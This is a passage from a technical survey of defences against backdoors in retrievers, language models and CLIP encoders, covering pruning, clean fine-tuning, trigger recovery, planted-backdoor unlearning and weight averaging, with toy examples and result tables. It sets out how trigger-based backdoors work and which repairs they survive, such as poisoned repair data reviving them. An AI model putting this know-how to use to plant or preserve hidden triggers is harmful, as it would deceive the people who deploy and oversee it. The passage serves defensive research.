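Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) make the case for pruning in *Fine-Pruning*. They reason that a classifier that learned a backdoor without losing accuracy on clean inputs must have had spare capacity. In their backdoored networks, some neurons were nearly inactive on clean inputs but active on inputs containing the trigger. The defender therefore runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer, and removes neurons from least to most active. The first neurons removed respond to neither kind of input, so nothing changes. As pruning continues, the backdoor begins to fail, and the defender stops when accuracy on clean inputs falls.

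Pruning neurons until accuracy had dropped by more than 4% cut attack success from 99% to 0% for a face recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The backdoors failed only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the neurons that clean inputs use. Liu and colleagues built such an attack and countered it by fine-tuning the network after pruning. In a network whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive, a neuron that stays inactive on clean data gets no gradient from it, so fine-tuning can't change that neuron but pruning can remove it. Fine-tuning can then alter a backdoor in the active neurons that pruning leaves in place. In the best cases, the combination cut attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.4%.

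Magnitude pruning, borrowed from model compression, removes the individual weights closest to zero. Head pruning removes whole attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that determine which other tokens each token takes information from.

### One trigger word in a clean batch

Contrastive training on clean pairs can leave a backdoor untouched. Take the trigger "kindly" again, with a toy encoder that adds up the word vectors of a query and multiplies the sum $h$ by

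$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-0.72\\0&1&0.96\end{pmatrix}$$

Ordinary words have a zero in the third coordinate, and "kindly" has the vector (0, 0, 1). The word vectors in the question about the town's bridge sum to (1, 0, 0), so the encoder outputs (1, 0). With "kindly" in front, the sum is (1, 0, 1) and the output is (0.28, 0.96), which is closest to the shoe advertisement's vector.

If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the encoder's output, the gradient for the matrix is $gh^{\top}$. For the clean question, the third column of this gradient is zero. The word vector for "kindly" gets no gradient either, because the word isn't in the query. Clean training could change the other two columns of the matrix, and the trigger would still push every query by (−0.72, 0.96). AdamW, a common optimiser, also shrinks weights a little at each step, but at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a typical weight decay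 of 0.01, 3,000 steps would shrink the word vector by only 0.06%.

A real encoder is unlikely to have a channel used only by the trigger, so clean training will give some gradient to the weights the trigger uses. Suppose "please" has the vector (0, 0, 0.1). A question containing "please" then gives the third column a gradient one-tenth the size of the first column's. Optimisers like AdamW scale small gradients up, so the column may move faster than this ratio implies, but they can't scale up a gradient of zero. The update will move the column in whatever direction helps match that question to its passage, which may not weaken the backdoor.

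The pressure is much stronger if a clean query contains the trigger. At a temperature of 0.1, the bridge question paired with its correct passage has a loss of 4.42 with the trigger and 0.18 without it. When the trigger is present, the gradient also reaches its word vector.

Magnitude pruning would fail on this encoder. The trigger's weights, 0.72 and 0.96, are nearly as large as the others, so removing the smallest third of the entries would remove only the two zeros. Ranking the three coordinates by average activation on varied clean queries would put the third coordinate last, and pruning that coordinate would remove the backdoor.

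### Thirty epochs on a backdoored retriever

Xu and colleagues tried fine-tuning and magnitude pruning on their untargeted E5 retriever, whose trigger is "author". They trained it on the 27,500 clean pairs for 5 to 30 epochs (passes over the data), with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 256. In the pruned version, they first set the smallest 30% of the weights in the linear layers to zero and kept them at zero during training. They tested the resulting retrievers on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several documents.

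| | HotpotQA, clean F1 | HotpotQA, triggered F1 | TriviaQA, clean F1 | TriviaQA, triggered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored retriever | 54.0 | 25.6 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |

These are the best results from each series, taken from the checkpoint with the highest F1 on triggered questions. Xu and colleagues could select that checkpoint because they knew the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know it could not. Training longer did not consistently improve the results. On HotpotQA, fine-tuning raised F1 on clean questions to 55.5, the same as the original retriever's score, so a defender who tested only clean questions would think the repair had worked perfectly.

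The failure can't be due to a rare trigger, because "author" is an ordinary word. If it is as common in the training queries as in TriviaQA or MuSiQue, between 220 and 825 of the 27,500 contain it. Over 30 epochs, the model would see such queries 6,600 to 24,750 times, each time paired with the right passage, which should have done a lot to weaken the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the clean queries contained the word, so there may have been fewer than this. The model may also have learned little from the clean pairs. The attacker's training mix had 27,500 clean pairs too, and if they were the same ones, the backdoored model had already learned to fit them. A defender with fresh data might then do better. F1 may also have missed some progress, because the search agent reads only the top three passages. A useful passage that rose from 5,000th place to tenth would not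 have improved its answers.

The experiment covers one backdoor in one retriever, and it isn't evidence against Fine-Pruning. Xu and colleagues did not rank neurons by activation and did not prune the embedding table, which holds the trigger's word vector.

### Other ways to choose what to prune

There are reasons to doubt that pruning neurons by activation would repair a retriever. When Li, Pang and colleagues pruned contrastively trained image encoders this way, accuracy fell about as fast as attack success. BERT-based encoders such as E5 also use an activation function that rarely outputs exactly zero, so few of their neurons are completely inactive.

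Channel Lipschitzness pruning did better on those image encoders, and it needs no data to rank the channels. It uses the weights alone to compute an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input. It then removes channels whose limit is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average, on the theory that a trigger depends on unusually sensitive channels. The choice of $u$ matters more in contrastive models, where values from 2.2 to 3.0 worked, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 in a model trained with labels. Li, Pang and colleagues chose 2.4 by finding where accuracy began to fall, which required test data. The method also helped after an incomplete clean-up of the training set, where it cut attack success from 43.8% to 12.6% and lowered accuracy by about two points.

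*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tests the pruning of attention heads in BERT models that classify film reviews. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a biblical or poetic style triggered the other. The paper's gradient-based method removes the heads whose weights have the smallest loss gradients on clean data, and stops before accuracy falls below 85%. It then applies the same cuts to the downloaded model and fine-tunes it on about 60,000 labelled examples. The table gives the share of negative reviews that the model still classified as positive.

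| Repair | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Head pruning by gradient | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Head pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Head pruning by layer, heavier in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |

Accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% in every row. Most of the benefit came from raising the learning rate. The best pruning method beat the higher-rate baseline by 1.6 points on one trigger and 0.1 on the other, well within the spread of almost 4 points that Chapagain and colleagues report for that baseline. They give no figure for a model that never had a backdoor. That model would misclassify some rewritten reviews too, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining 28% to 32% is due to the backdoor.

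Head pruning could be adapted to a retriever by scoring the heads with the contrastive loss and using search quality on held-out queries to decide when to stop pruning.

### What worked on image-text encoders

The best results with clean data are for CLIP models. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model on 3 million image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 linked a small patch to captions about bananas. They then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. With the ordinary contrastive loss, attack success fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

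CleanCLIP adds a loss that compares each image with an altered copy of itself and each caption with an altered copy of itself:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{self}}$$

This cut attack success to 10.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. The added loss alone cut attack success further, to 0.9%, but accuracy fell to 13.1% because nothing kept the images aligned with their captions. On OpenAI's much stronger CLIP, which Bansal and colleagues had backdoored, CleanCLIP cut attack success from 94.6% to 17% using 250,000 pairs.

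Bansal and colleagues argue that training on images and captions separately breaks the link between the trigger and the target caption. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, suspect the simpler reason that the altered copies happened to resemble the triggers. Random noise looks like some of the distortions that CleanCLIP applies, but stripes and printed text don't. With a striped patch as the trigger, attack success stayed roughly constant even at a very large $\lambda$. Adding stripes to the alterations let CleanCLIP remove a backdoor triggered by stripes, but not one triggered by a text watermark.

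Their own method, PAR, pushes the model away from its backdoored state:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\big(S_{\text{image}}+S_{\text{text}}\big)$$

Each $S$ is the mean squared distance between the new and old vectors for the same clean inputs, and it drops out of the loss once it exceeds 2.15. For vectors of length 1, that distance corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, so the new vectors end up roughly at right angles to the old ones. This doesn't guarantee a repair, because reversing the sign of every image and caption vector would give the largest possible distance, 4, and leave every similarity score unchanged, including those the backdoor depends on.

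PAR usually worked better than CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues gave both methods 250,000 clean pairs and tested them on COCO, a set of captioned photographs. The table shows how often a triggered image still retrieved the attacker's caption in the top five. Before repair, this happened at least 85% of the time in every case.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | Vision transformer, CleanCLIP | Vision transformer, PAR |
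|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 19.4% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Striped patch | 52.1% | 20.9% | 84.7% | 51.6% |
| Faint stripes over the image | 76.0% | 5.0% | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| Faint triangles | 71.6% | 24.1% | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| Text watermark | 32.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 45.4% |
| BadCLIP | 62.6% | 31.2% | 28.5% | 27.1% |

Both repairs lowered ordinary retrieval scores by about two to four points. A retriever also needs its own backdoor test. After PAR, the triangle backdoor succeeded on 15.9% of images when the vision transformer classified ImageNet pictures, but on 91.5% in retrieval. Part of the gap comes from counting the top five results rather than only the first, but a language model that reads five passages would also see a planted result anywhere in the top five.

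A newer comparison in *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these repairs depend on the clean data. They repaired backdoored vision transformers with either 500,000 image-caption pairs from the web or 20,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the attack success remaining after repair.

| Backdoor | Plain fine-tuning, 500,000 | CleanCLIP, 500,000 | PAR, 500,000 | Plain fine-tuning, 20,000 | CleanCLIP, 20,000 | PAR, 20,000 |
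|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 44.1% | 31.5% | 41.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 75.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.1% | 33.4% | 0.1% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 22.8% | 8.0% | 43.2% | 93.2% | 91.0% | 80.1% |
| BadEncoder | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 25.7% |
| BadCLIP | 89.6% | 77.5% | 19.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BadVision | 38.1% | 18.4% | 11.8% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |

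Plain fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor given enough data, though it never got BadCLIP below 89%. PAR is also no longer clearly better than CleanCLIP here.

GARD needs only the 20,000 pictures. It searches for two alterations, a patch and a faint change to the whole image, that each move a clean image's embedding as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to ignore them. Attack success fell below 1% for all six backdoors, on both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50. When the encoder was trained with the same contrastive loss but no altered images, attack success stayed at 99.9% for BadCLIP and 73.9% for BadVision.

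CleanCLIP's failures and GARD's success both fit the toy example. Clean training helps when some of its inputs activate the path that the trigger uses. An easy way to do this for a retriever would be to insert random words into the clean queries and keep them paired with their correct passages. One insertion per query, over 30 epochs of 27,500 queries, would use each word in a 30,000-word vocabulary about 27 times. Xu and colleagues didn't try this, and it wouldn't cover triggers that are phrases or grammatical errors.

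### Choosing the data, the learning rate and the layers

More clean data usually helps, but the gain can be uneven. Against the patch backdoor, CleanCLIP left attack success at 53.0% with 10,000 clean pairs, 50.3% with 50,000, and 10.5% with 100,000. Two of the other three backdoors were already below 6% with 10,000 pairs, so the amount of data that works against one backdoor doesn't reliably predict how much another needs.

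The source of the clean data also matters. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the 100,000 pairs with the same number from COCO, the patch backdoor still worked on 29.3% of images, compared with 2.5% for pairs from SBU, another caption collection. But a backdoor triggered by a faint overlay worked on 0% of images with COCO and 19.7% with SBU. Both substitutes lowered accuracy from about 19% to 15%.

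Synthetic data may be an adequate substitute for real data. Singh and colleagues ran PAR on the vision transformer with the striped patch, using 250,000 computer-generated images and captions. Attack success in retrieval was 22.6%, versus 53.5% with as many real pairs. Ordinary retrieval improved slightly, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 54.4% to 50.0%. A team with few real queries could have a language model write queries for its own documents, though nobody has shown that this removes a retriever's backdoor.

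Xu and colleagues used only one learning rate for these repairs, and the BERT results suggest that a higher one is worth trying. PAR starts at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and lowers the rate during training, so that the model first moves away from the backdoor and then recovers its quality. The defender can raise the rate until clean retrieval starts to get worse, but can't tell whether the backdoor is weakening.

Training only some of the layers takes less compute but is riskier. Li, Pang and colleagues truncated a backdoored image encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on the output of the remaining layers. Attack success rose from 15.2% at the earliest cut to 86.4% at the last, while accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1%. The backdoor developed gradually alongside the useful features, so no single layer was an obvious place to repair. Freezing a text encoder's embedding table would also prevent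 fine-tuning from correcting the trigger's word vector.

### Encoding the corpus again

After a document encoder is repaired, the corpus must be encoded again to build a new index, which can take more computing than the repair itself. Xu and colleagues re-encoded their Wikipedia corpus of about 21 million passages for each checkpoint they tested. Each training query came with 16 passages, so five epochs of repair processed about 2.3 million texts. If a training step takes three times as much computing per text as encoding alone, one new index takes about three times as much computing as the repair. At 768 four-byte numbers per passage, the index also takes about 65 gigabytes of storage, or twice that if the team keeps the old index in case the repair goes wrong.

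A team comparing several repairs can test them on a sample of the corpus and build a full index only for the one it chooses. The sample should be random and large enough to contain plausible wrong answers, because retrieval from a small collection is easier.

A defender can also keep the document vectors and fine-tune only the query encoder. If the model uses one network for both queries and documents, the defender can fine-tune a separate copy for queries. This avoids rebuilding the index, but it rules out PAR, which works by moving the vectors away from their old positions. It also leaves the document encoder and the stored vectors unrepaired. That may be acceptable for a trigger like "author", which acts through the query. If the backdoor favours documents that carry a mark, the stored vectors of those documents still reflect the mark, and the unrepaired encoder will give the same advantage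 to any marked document added later.

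## Repairing by unlearning a recovered or planted trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger can add it to clean queries, so that training updates the weights the trigger uses. Without a recovered trigger, the defender can plant a new backdoor and train the model to unlearn it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

### Training the encoder to ignore a recovered trigger

This kind of training works well when the defender knows the real trigger. *PoisonBench* (2024) reports that poisoned language models lost their backdoors after training on triggered prompts paired with normal answers. For an embedding model, the "normal answer" to a triggered query is the vector that the query has without the trigger. If $\hat t$ is the recovered trigger and $\theta_0$ the suspect weights, the defender trains new weights $\theta$ to minimise

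$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_x\lVert f_\theta(x\oplus\hat t)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_x\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

This resembles the Patronus repair, except that both terms use the old clean vectors as fixed targets. If only the query encoder changes, the existing document index remains usable.

This example reuses the toy encoder from the previous section, in which "kindly" is the only word that uses the matrix's third column, (−0.72, 0.96). The query is again the bridge question, its matching document is A at (0.96, 0.28), and the scanner has correctly recovered "kindly" as the trigger.

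| | Clean query | Score with A | Triggered query | Score with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | (1, 0) | 0.96 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 |
| After one step | (1.36, −0.48) | 0.81 | (1, 0) | 0.96 |
| After training | (1, 0) | 0.96 | (1, 0) | 0.96 |

The first step, at a learning rate of 0.25, changes the first and third columns equally because the triggered input uses both. This step puts the triggered query in the right place but also moves the clean one. The second term then moves the clean query back. With $\lambda=1$, training ends with the first column restored and the third at zero.

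### When the recovered trigger is not the real one

Suppose the search returns (0, 0, 0.5), an embedding that matches no word and has half the strength of "kindly". Training the encoder to ignore it still drives the third column to zero, so the repair works. If the search instead returns "river", with the vector (0, 1, 0), the third column gets no gradient and "kindly" still triggers the backdoor. The encoder also learns to ignore a word that matters in questions about rivers.

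The recovered trigger can look quite different from the real one, as long as it acts through the same weights. Experiments on CLIP image encoders show both outcomes.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) begins by estimating which class the attacker targeted. It finds one perturbation that makes the model misclassify images in general, then picks the class whose share of the predictions rises most. On a model with a backdoor targeting "mushroom", that class's share rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

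InverTune then searches for a mask and pattern that move images towards the target's caption, while keeping the mask small and the images similar to the originals. It identifies the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and retrains only those. One loss term makes these neurons' activations similar with and without the trigger, and another preserves the match between clean images and captions. When Sun and colleagues removed the second term, attack success fell to 0.004%, but accuracy also fell to 0.12%.

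In their own tests on a ResNet-50, InverTune cut the success of six attacks from between 80% and 98% to about 1% or less. For BadCLIP, attack success fell from 98.4% to 0.5% and accuracy from 58.3% to 55.3%. Recovering the trigger mattered a great deal. When they skipped that step and trained on the general perturbation instead, average attack success was 53.2%, compared with 0.13% for the full method. (Their main results imply an average of 0.34% for the same six attacks, which hardly changes the comparison.)

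InverTune's weak point is its guess at the backdoor's target. Wang and colleagues, who developed GARD, replaced BadCLIP's patch with a faint change over the whole image and kept "banana" as the target. InverTune identified the target as "screen", and the backdoor still worked on 72.6% of images after the repair. When they supplied the right target and changed nothing else, attack success fell to 3.5%. InverTune also picked the wrong target on BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image too, choosing "maraca" instead of "mushroom".

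A text retriever has no list of classes to pick the target from, so this step would have the same problems as scanning.

### GARD and the comparison on six attacks

GARD trains the encoder to ignore a faint whole-image change and a 32-by-32-pixel patch, so it needs no guess at the trigger or its target. For each batch, it optimises both alterations in six gradient steps, then minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathcal L_{\text{whole}}+0.8\,\mathcal L_{\text{patch}}$$

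where each of the last two terms is the average of $1-\cos(f(x'),f(x))$ over the altered images $x'$, with the clean vector $f(x)$ held fixed during the update.

Wang and colleagues compared the repairs on the same backdoored vision transformers. Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images, then attack success rate, both as percentages.

| Backdoor | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning, 500,000 pairs | InverTune, 50,000 images | GARD, 20,000 images |
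|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 60.0 / 99.9 | 56.4 / 44.1 | 57.3 / 6.1 | 59.4 / 0.1 |
| Blended | 60.2 / 99.9 | 56.7 / 75.7 | 58.3 / 2.0 | 59.2 / 0.0 |
| SIG | 60.1 / 99.6 | 56.5 / 22.8 | 58.6 / 9.9 | 57.6 / 0.9 |
| BadEncoder | 62.9 / 99.4 | 56.4 / 0.1 | 58.6 / 0.5 | 61.7 / 0.1 |
| BadCLIP | 60.6 / 99.9 | 57.0 / 89.6 | 58.0 / 4.7 | 61.0 / 0.8 |
| BadVision | 61.3 / 99.6 | 56.4 / 38.1 | 57.2 / 55.7 | 60.4 / 0.6 |

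CleanCLIP and PAR, also with 500,000 pairs, ended with accuracy between 51.6% and 55.3%. InverTune doesn't seem to depend on its larger set of pictures. With the 20,000 pictures GARD used, attack success after its repair was similar for every backdoor except BadEncoder, where it rose from 0.5% to 7.1%.

The accuracy figures overstate how well GARD preserves clean performance, because its clean data also came from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues instead gave it 20,000 ordinary image-caption pairs for a test of matching images to captions. Attack success was at most 2.6%, but clean retrieval fell from 81.3% to 77.5% on average, which is a meaningful loss for a search system, and from 81.1% to 73.5% for the SIG model. InverTune kept clean retrieval at 80.4%, but BadVision still worked half the time.

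GARD's patch doesn't need to match the attacker's in size or position. BadCLIP's trigger was a 16-by-16 patch in the bottom-right corner, while GARD's was larger and in the centre. But the type of change mattered. When GARD was run without its patch, BadCLIP still worked on 99.8% of images, and when it was run without its whole-image change, BadVision still worked on 36.6%.

General perturbations work in GARD but failed in the InverTune ablation. GARD computes new perturbations throughout training, uses two types and trains for ten passes over 20,000 images, whereas InverTune's final step retrains selected neurons on a single batch of 64. Wang and colleagues credit the repeated search for perturbations, but no experiment tests these differences separately.

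The amount of clean data also matters. GARD left BadVision working on 87.6% of images when given 1,000 clean pictures, and on 15.9% when given 10,000. The purity of the data matters even more. Adding one triggered picture labelled with the attacker's target to the 20,000 raised BadCLIP's success rate after repair from 0.8% to 19.0%. Adding two raised it to 68.7%, and adding twenty raised it to 98.8%, while clean accuracy stayed near 60%. Someone who collects repair data from the same websites as the attacker's training data could easily include two poisoned examples.

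A text version of GARD could insert a word embedding, adjust it to move the query vector as far as possible, and then train the encoder to ignore it. However, this could also train the encoder to ignore words that should move the query vector, such as "not" or "cathedral". A trusted reference could help screen those out, but nobody seems to have tested this on a retriever.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

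Planted-backdoor repair does not require finding the attacker's trigger. The defender chooses a trigger, trains the model to misbehave when that trigger appears, then trains the model to behave normally on the same inputs. This removes the attacker's backdoor only if both backdoors depend on some of the same parameters or activations.

The clearest evidence of sharing comes from language models. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_l$ at layer $l$, averaged over prompts:

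$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_l(x\oplus t)-h_l(x)\big)$$

All their main backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same type (such as two odd strings or two writing styles) had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

Some similarity is expected when two triggers produce the same kind of answer, so Iwahana and colleagues also compared the backdoors with a jailbreak suffix, which gets harmful answers without changing the model. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave similar answers, the two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix. But the model had learned both backdoors in the same training run, which might encourage sharing, whereas a defender with a downloaded checkpoint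 would plant the second one later.

The repair did work in that later setting. Across three models and three types of trigger, attack success fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. On Llama, attack success was still 24–88% after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. After the repair, the score for general helpfulness rose slightly on Llama but fell on Mistral from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

To use this method, the defender needs to know the attacker's aim. When the planted backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult, removing it barely weakened an unknown backdoor that allowed harmful answers. A retriever's owner rarely knows which kind of backdoor to expect, let alone which page it might promote.

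Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report broader transfer with a method called Locphylax. It plants two triggers and adds a loss that pulls their final-layer activations together:

$$\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $I_k$ contains the examples with trigger $k$, $\mu_k$ is the average of their activations, and $k'$ is the other trigger. In one model, the attacker's trigger put "Aha" before the answer, and the defender's triggers produced "What can I say". In the final layer, the activations for inputs with the attacker's trigger moved close to those for inputs with the defender's triggers. Lin and colleagues explain that the defender's planted answer overwrites the attacker's, so correcting one also corrects the other.

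On sentiment classification by three language models, Locphylax reduced average attack success from more than 94% to between 2.9% and 5.9%. Another experiment tested the effect of disabling individual attention heads in one of the models. Before the new backdoors were planted, the most important layer was layer 18, and disabling a head there reduced the original backdoor's success by 40% on average. Afterwards, the most important layer was layer 4, where the new backdoors were, and the reduction was 94%. This is more direct evidence of a shared route than the plots of clustered activations, though it covers one model and one trigger phrase.

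In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) plant harmless extra data instead of a backdoor and then unlearn it. They report attack success of about 1% in language models. They object that nobody has validated Locphylax's assumption in practice, although their own method relies on a similar transfer. BackFlush also includes a detection test, based on the observation that a backdoored model learns a new backdoor more easily than a clean one. The test flags a model if its initial loss on a new trigger is much lower than a clean model's, so it needs a trusted clean model for comparison.

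### Testing BPO on a retriever

BPO (backdoor purification via overwriting, 2026) is a planted-backdoor method for image classifiers. Xu and colleagues adapted it to their E5 retriever. In the all-to-one version, every query with the defender's trigger $\delta$ learns to retrieve the same document. In the all-to-all version, each query learns to retrieve the document that belongs to another query. If $\tilde d_i$ is the wrong document, $d_i$ the right one and $\ell$ the retrieval loss, the planting and unlearning stages minimise

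$$\mathcal L_{\text{plant}}=\mathbb E_i\big[\ell(x_i,d_i)+\beta\,\ell(x_i^{\delta},\tilde d_i)\big]$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathbb E_i\big[\ell(x_i,d_i)+\gamma\,\ell(x_i^{\delta},d_i)\big]+10^{-4}\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The last term pushes weights towards zero. Planting lasted five epochs on the 27,500 clean pairs, and the model was tested after two, five and ten epochs of unlearning. The starting scores match those of the backdoor that retrieves the Pavia Cathedral page. The table shows the checkpoint with the best triggered F1 for each version and dataset.

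| | HotpotQA, clean F1 | HotpotQA, triggered F1 | TriviaQA, clean F1 | TriviaQA, triggered F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored retriever | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| BPO, all-to-all | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
| BPO, all-to-one | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

As intended, the all-to-one document's success rate on 512 training pairs rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning. But the attacker's backdoor survived, and triggered F1 was below its starting value at every checkpoint. The drops are too small to show that BPO strengthened the backdoor, but there is no sign of recovery.

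This test covered only one retriever with one backdoor. Xu and colleagues describe their version as an adaptation and leave a more effective one to future work. They also don't report how often the Pavia page still appeared after the repair, which would have measured the backdoor more directly than F1. Still, this is the only test here of repairing a planted backdoor in a retriever, and the repair failed in both versions.

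### Why unlearning the planted trigger proves little

The toy encoder can reproduce this failure. With a fourth column added, the defender can plant the made-up word "zorp", which uses only that column. Planting trains the column to push queries towards a chosen document, and unlearning sets it back to zero. No training query contains "kindly", so the third column never changes.

If "zorp" had used the third column, unlearning it would also have removed the "kindly" backdoor. In both cases the defender would see the planted trigger's success rate rise to 100% and then fall to 0%. From this, the defender can conclude that unlearning worked on the planted trigger, but can't tell whether it also removed the attacker's backdoor.

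Backdoors may be less likely to share a mechanism in retrievers than in language models. Language model backdoors that unlock harmful answers all have to overcome the same tendency to refuse, whereas two backdoors in a retriever can shift query embeddings in unrelated directions.

To test whether unlearning one backdoor also removes another, a defender can plant one as a stand-in for the attacker's, then plant and unlearn a second. If the stand-in still works, there is little reason to trust the method on the attacker's backdoor. If the stand-in disappears, that is encouraging, but the attacker's backdoor may use different weights. Even a low attack success rate on the real trigger would not prove that the backdoor is gone, since *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that repaired models can retain traces from which an attacker can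 reactivate it.

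## Repairing by averaging weights with other checkpoints

To repair a model by averaging, the defender takes several checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model and replaces each weight with its mean across them. If only one checkpoint carries the backdoor, averaging shrinks the weight changes that cause it and preserves what the checkpoints have in common. The defender doesn't need to search for a trigger or plant one.

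### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the base model, $\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}$, the same difference that a defender can inspect for signs of a backdoor. Averaging $n$ checkpoints gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i=\theta_{\text{base}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i$$

Averaging $n$ checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base scales each task vector by $1/n$ but leaves the base weights unchanged, so it does not weaken a backdoor that was already in the base.

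Many people who merge models instead use task arithmetic, which computes $\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i$ with a chosen scaling factor $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ to $1/n$ gives the average, but setting it to 1 adds every task vector at full strength, including the backdoored one.

Suppose that, on a triggered query, a planted document scores 0.30 above the best genuine document in the backdoored retriever and 0.20 below it in clean retrievers. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, an average in which the backdoored model had a share $\alpha$ would give the planted document a lead of

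$$0.30\alpha-0.20(1-\alpha)=0.50\alpha-0.20$$

The document stays on top only if $\alpha$ is above 40%.

| Models averaged, one of them backdoored | Backdoored share | Planted document's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | +0.30 |
| 2 | 50% | +0.05 |
| 3 | 33% | −0.03 |
| 5 | 20% | −0.10 |

Averaging the backdoored model with one clean checkpoint leaves the backdoor active, but adding a second clean checkpoint removes it. Even in the three-model average, though, the planted document trails the top result by only 0.03, so it could still rank second and reach the language model.

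Real networks are less simple because their output isn't proportional to their weights. Suppose the trigger acts through two weights in successive layers, both 1 in the backdoored model and 0 in a clean one. The effect is the product of the two weights. Averaging the models makes each weight 0.5, so the effect falls to 0.5 × 0.5, a quarter of its original strength instead of half.

Attention can have the opposite effect. If the trigger has an attention score of 8 and ten other tokens have scores of 0, the softmax gives the trigger 99.7% of the attention. Halving its score to 4 still leaves the trigger with 85%. The number of other checkpoints needed therefore has to be found by experiment.

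### Results on text classifiers

In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging as a repair and tested it mainly on BERT-base. They trained five backdoored film-review classifiers, each with a different kind of trigger and 20% of its data poisoned. All five backdoors produced the label "negative". The table shows attack success rates.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Those five plus a clean one | Clean model alone |
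|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Inserted sentence (InsertSent) | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure (Syntactic) | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Swapped synonyms (LWS) | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words linked to the label (BITE) | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

Averaging five backdoored models worked better than averaging one backdoored model with a clean one. Each model made up only a fifth of the average, and the other four had never learned its trigger. So the other models don't have to be clean, as long as they don't share the suspect model's trigger.

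Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model average on three other tasks and compared it with four defences. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and Z-Defense both need the training data. ONION uses a language model to detect and delete out-of-place words, and DAN compares each input's internal vectors with those of clean examples. The figures are attack success averaged over the five triggers.

| Task | No defence | ABL | Z-Defense | ONION | DAN | Averaging | Clean model |
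|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.0% | 54.5% | 39.6% | 81.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% | 18.4% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 96.8% | 96.4% | 57.1% | 88.8% | 27.2% | 50.5% | 42.4% |
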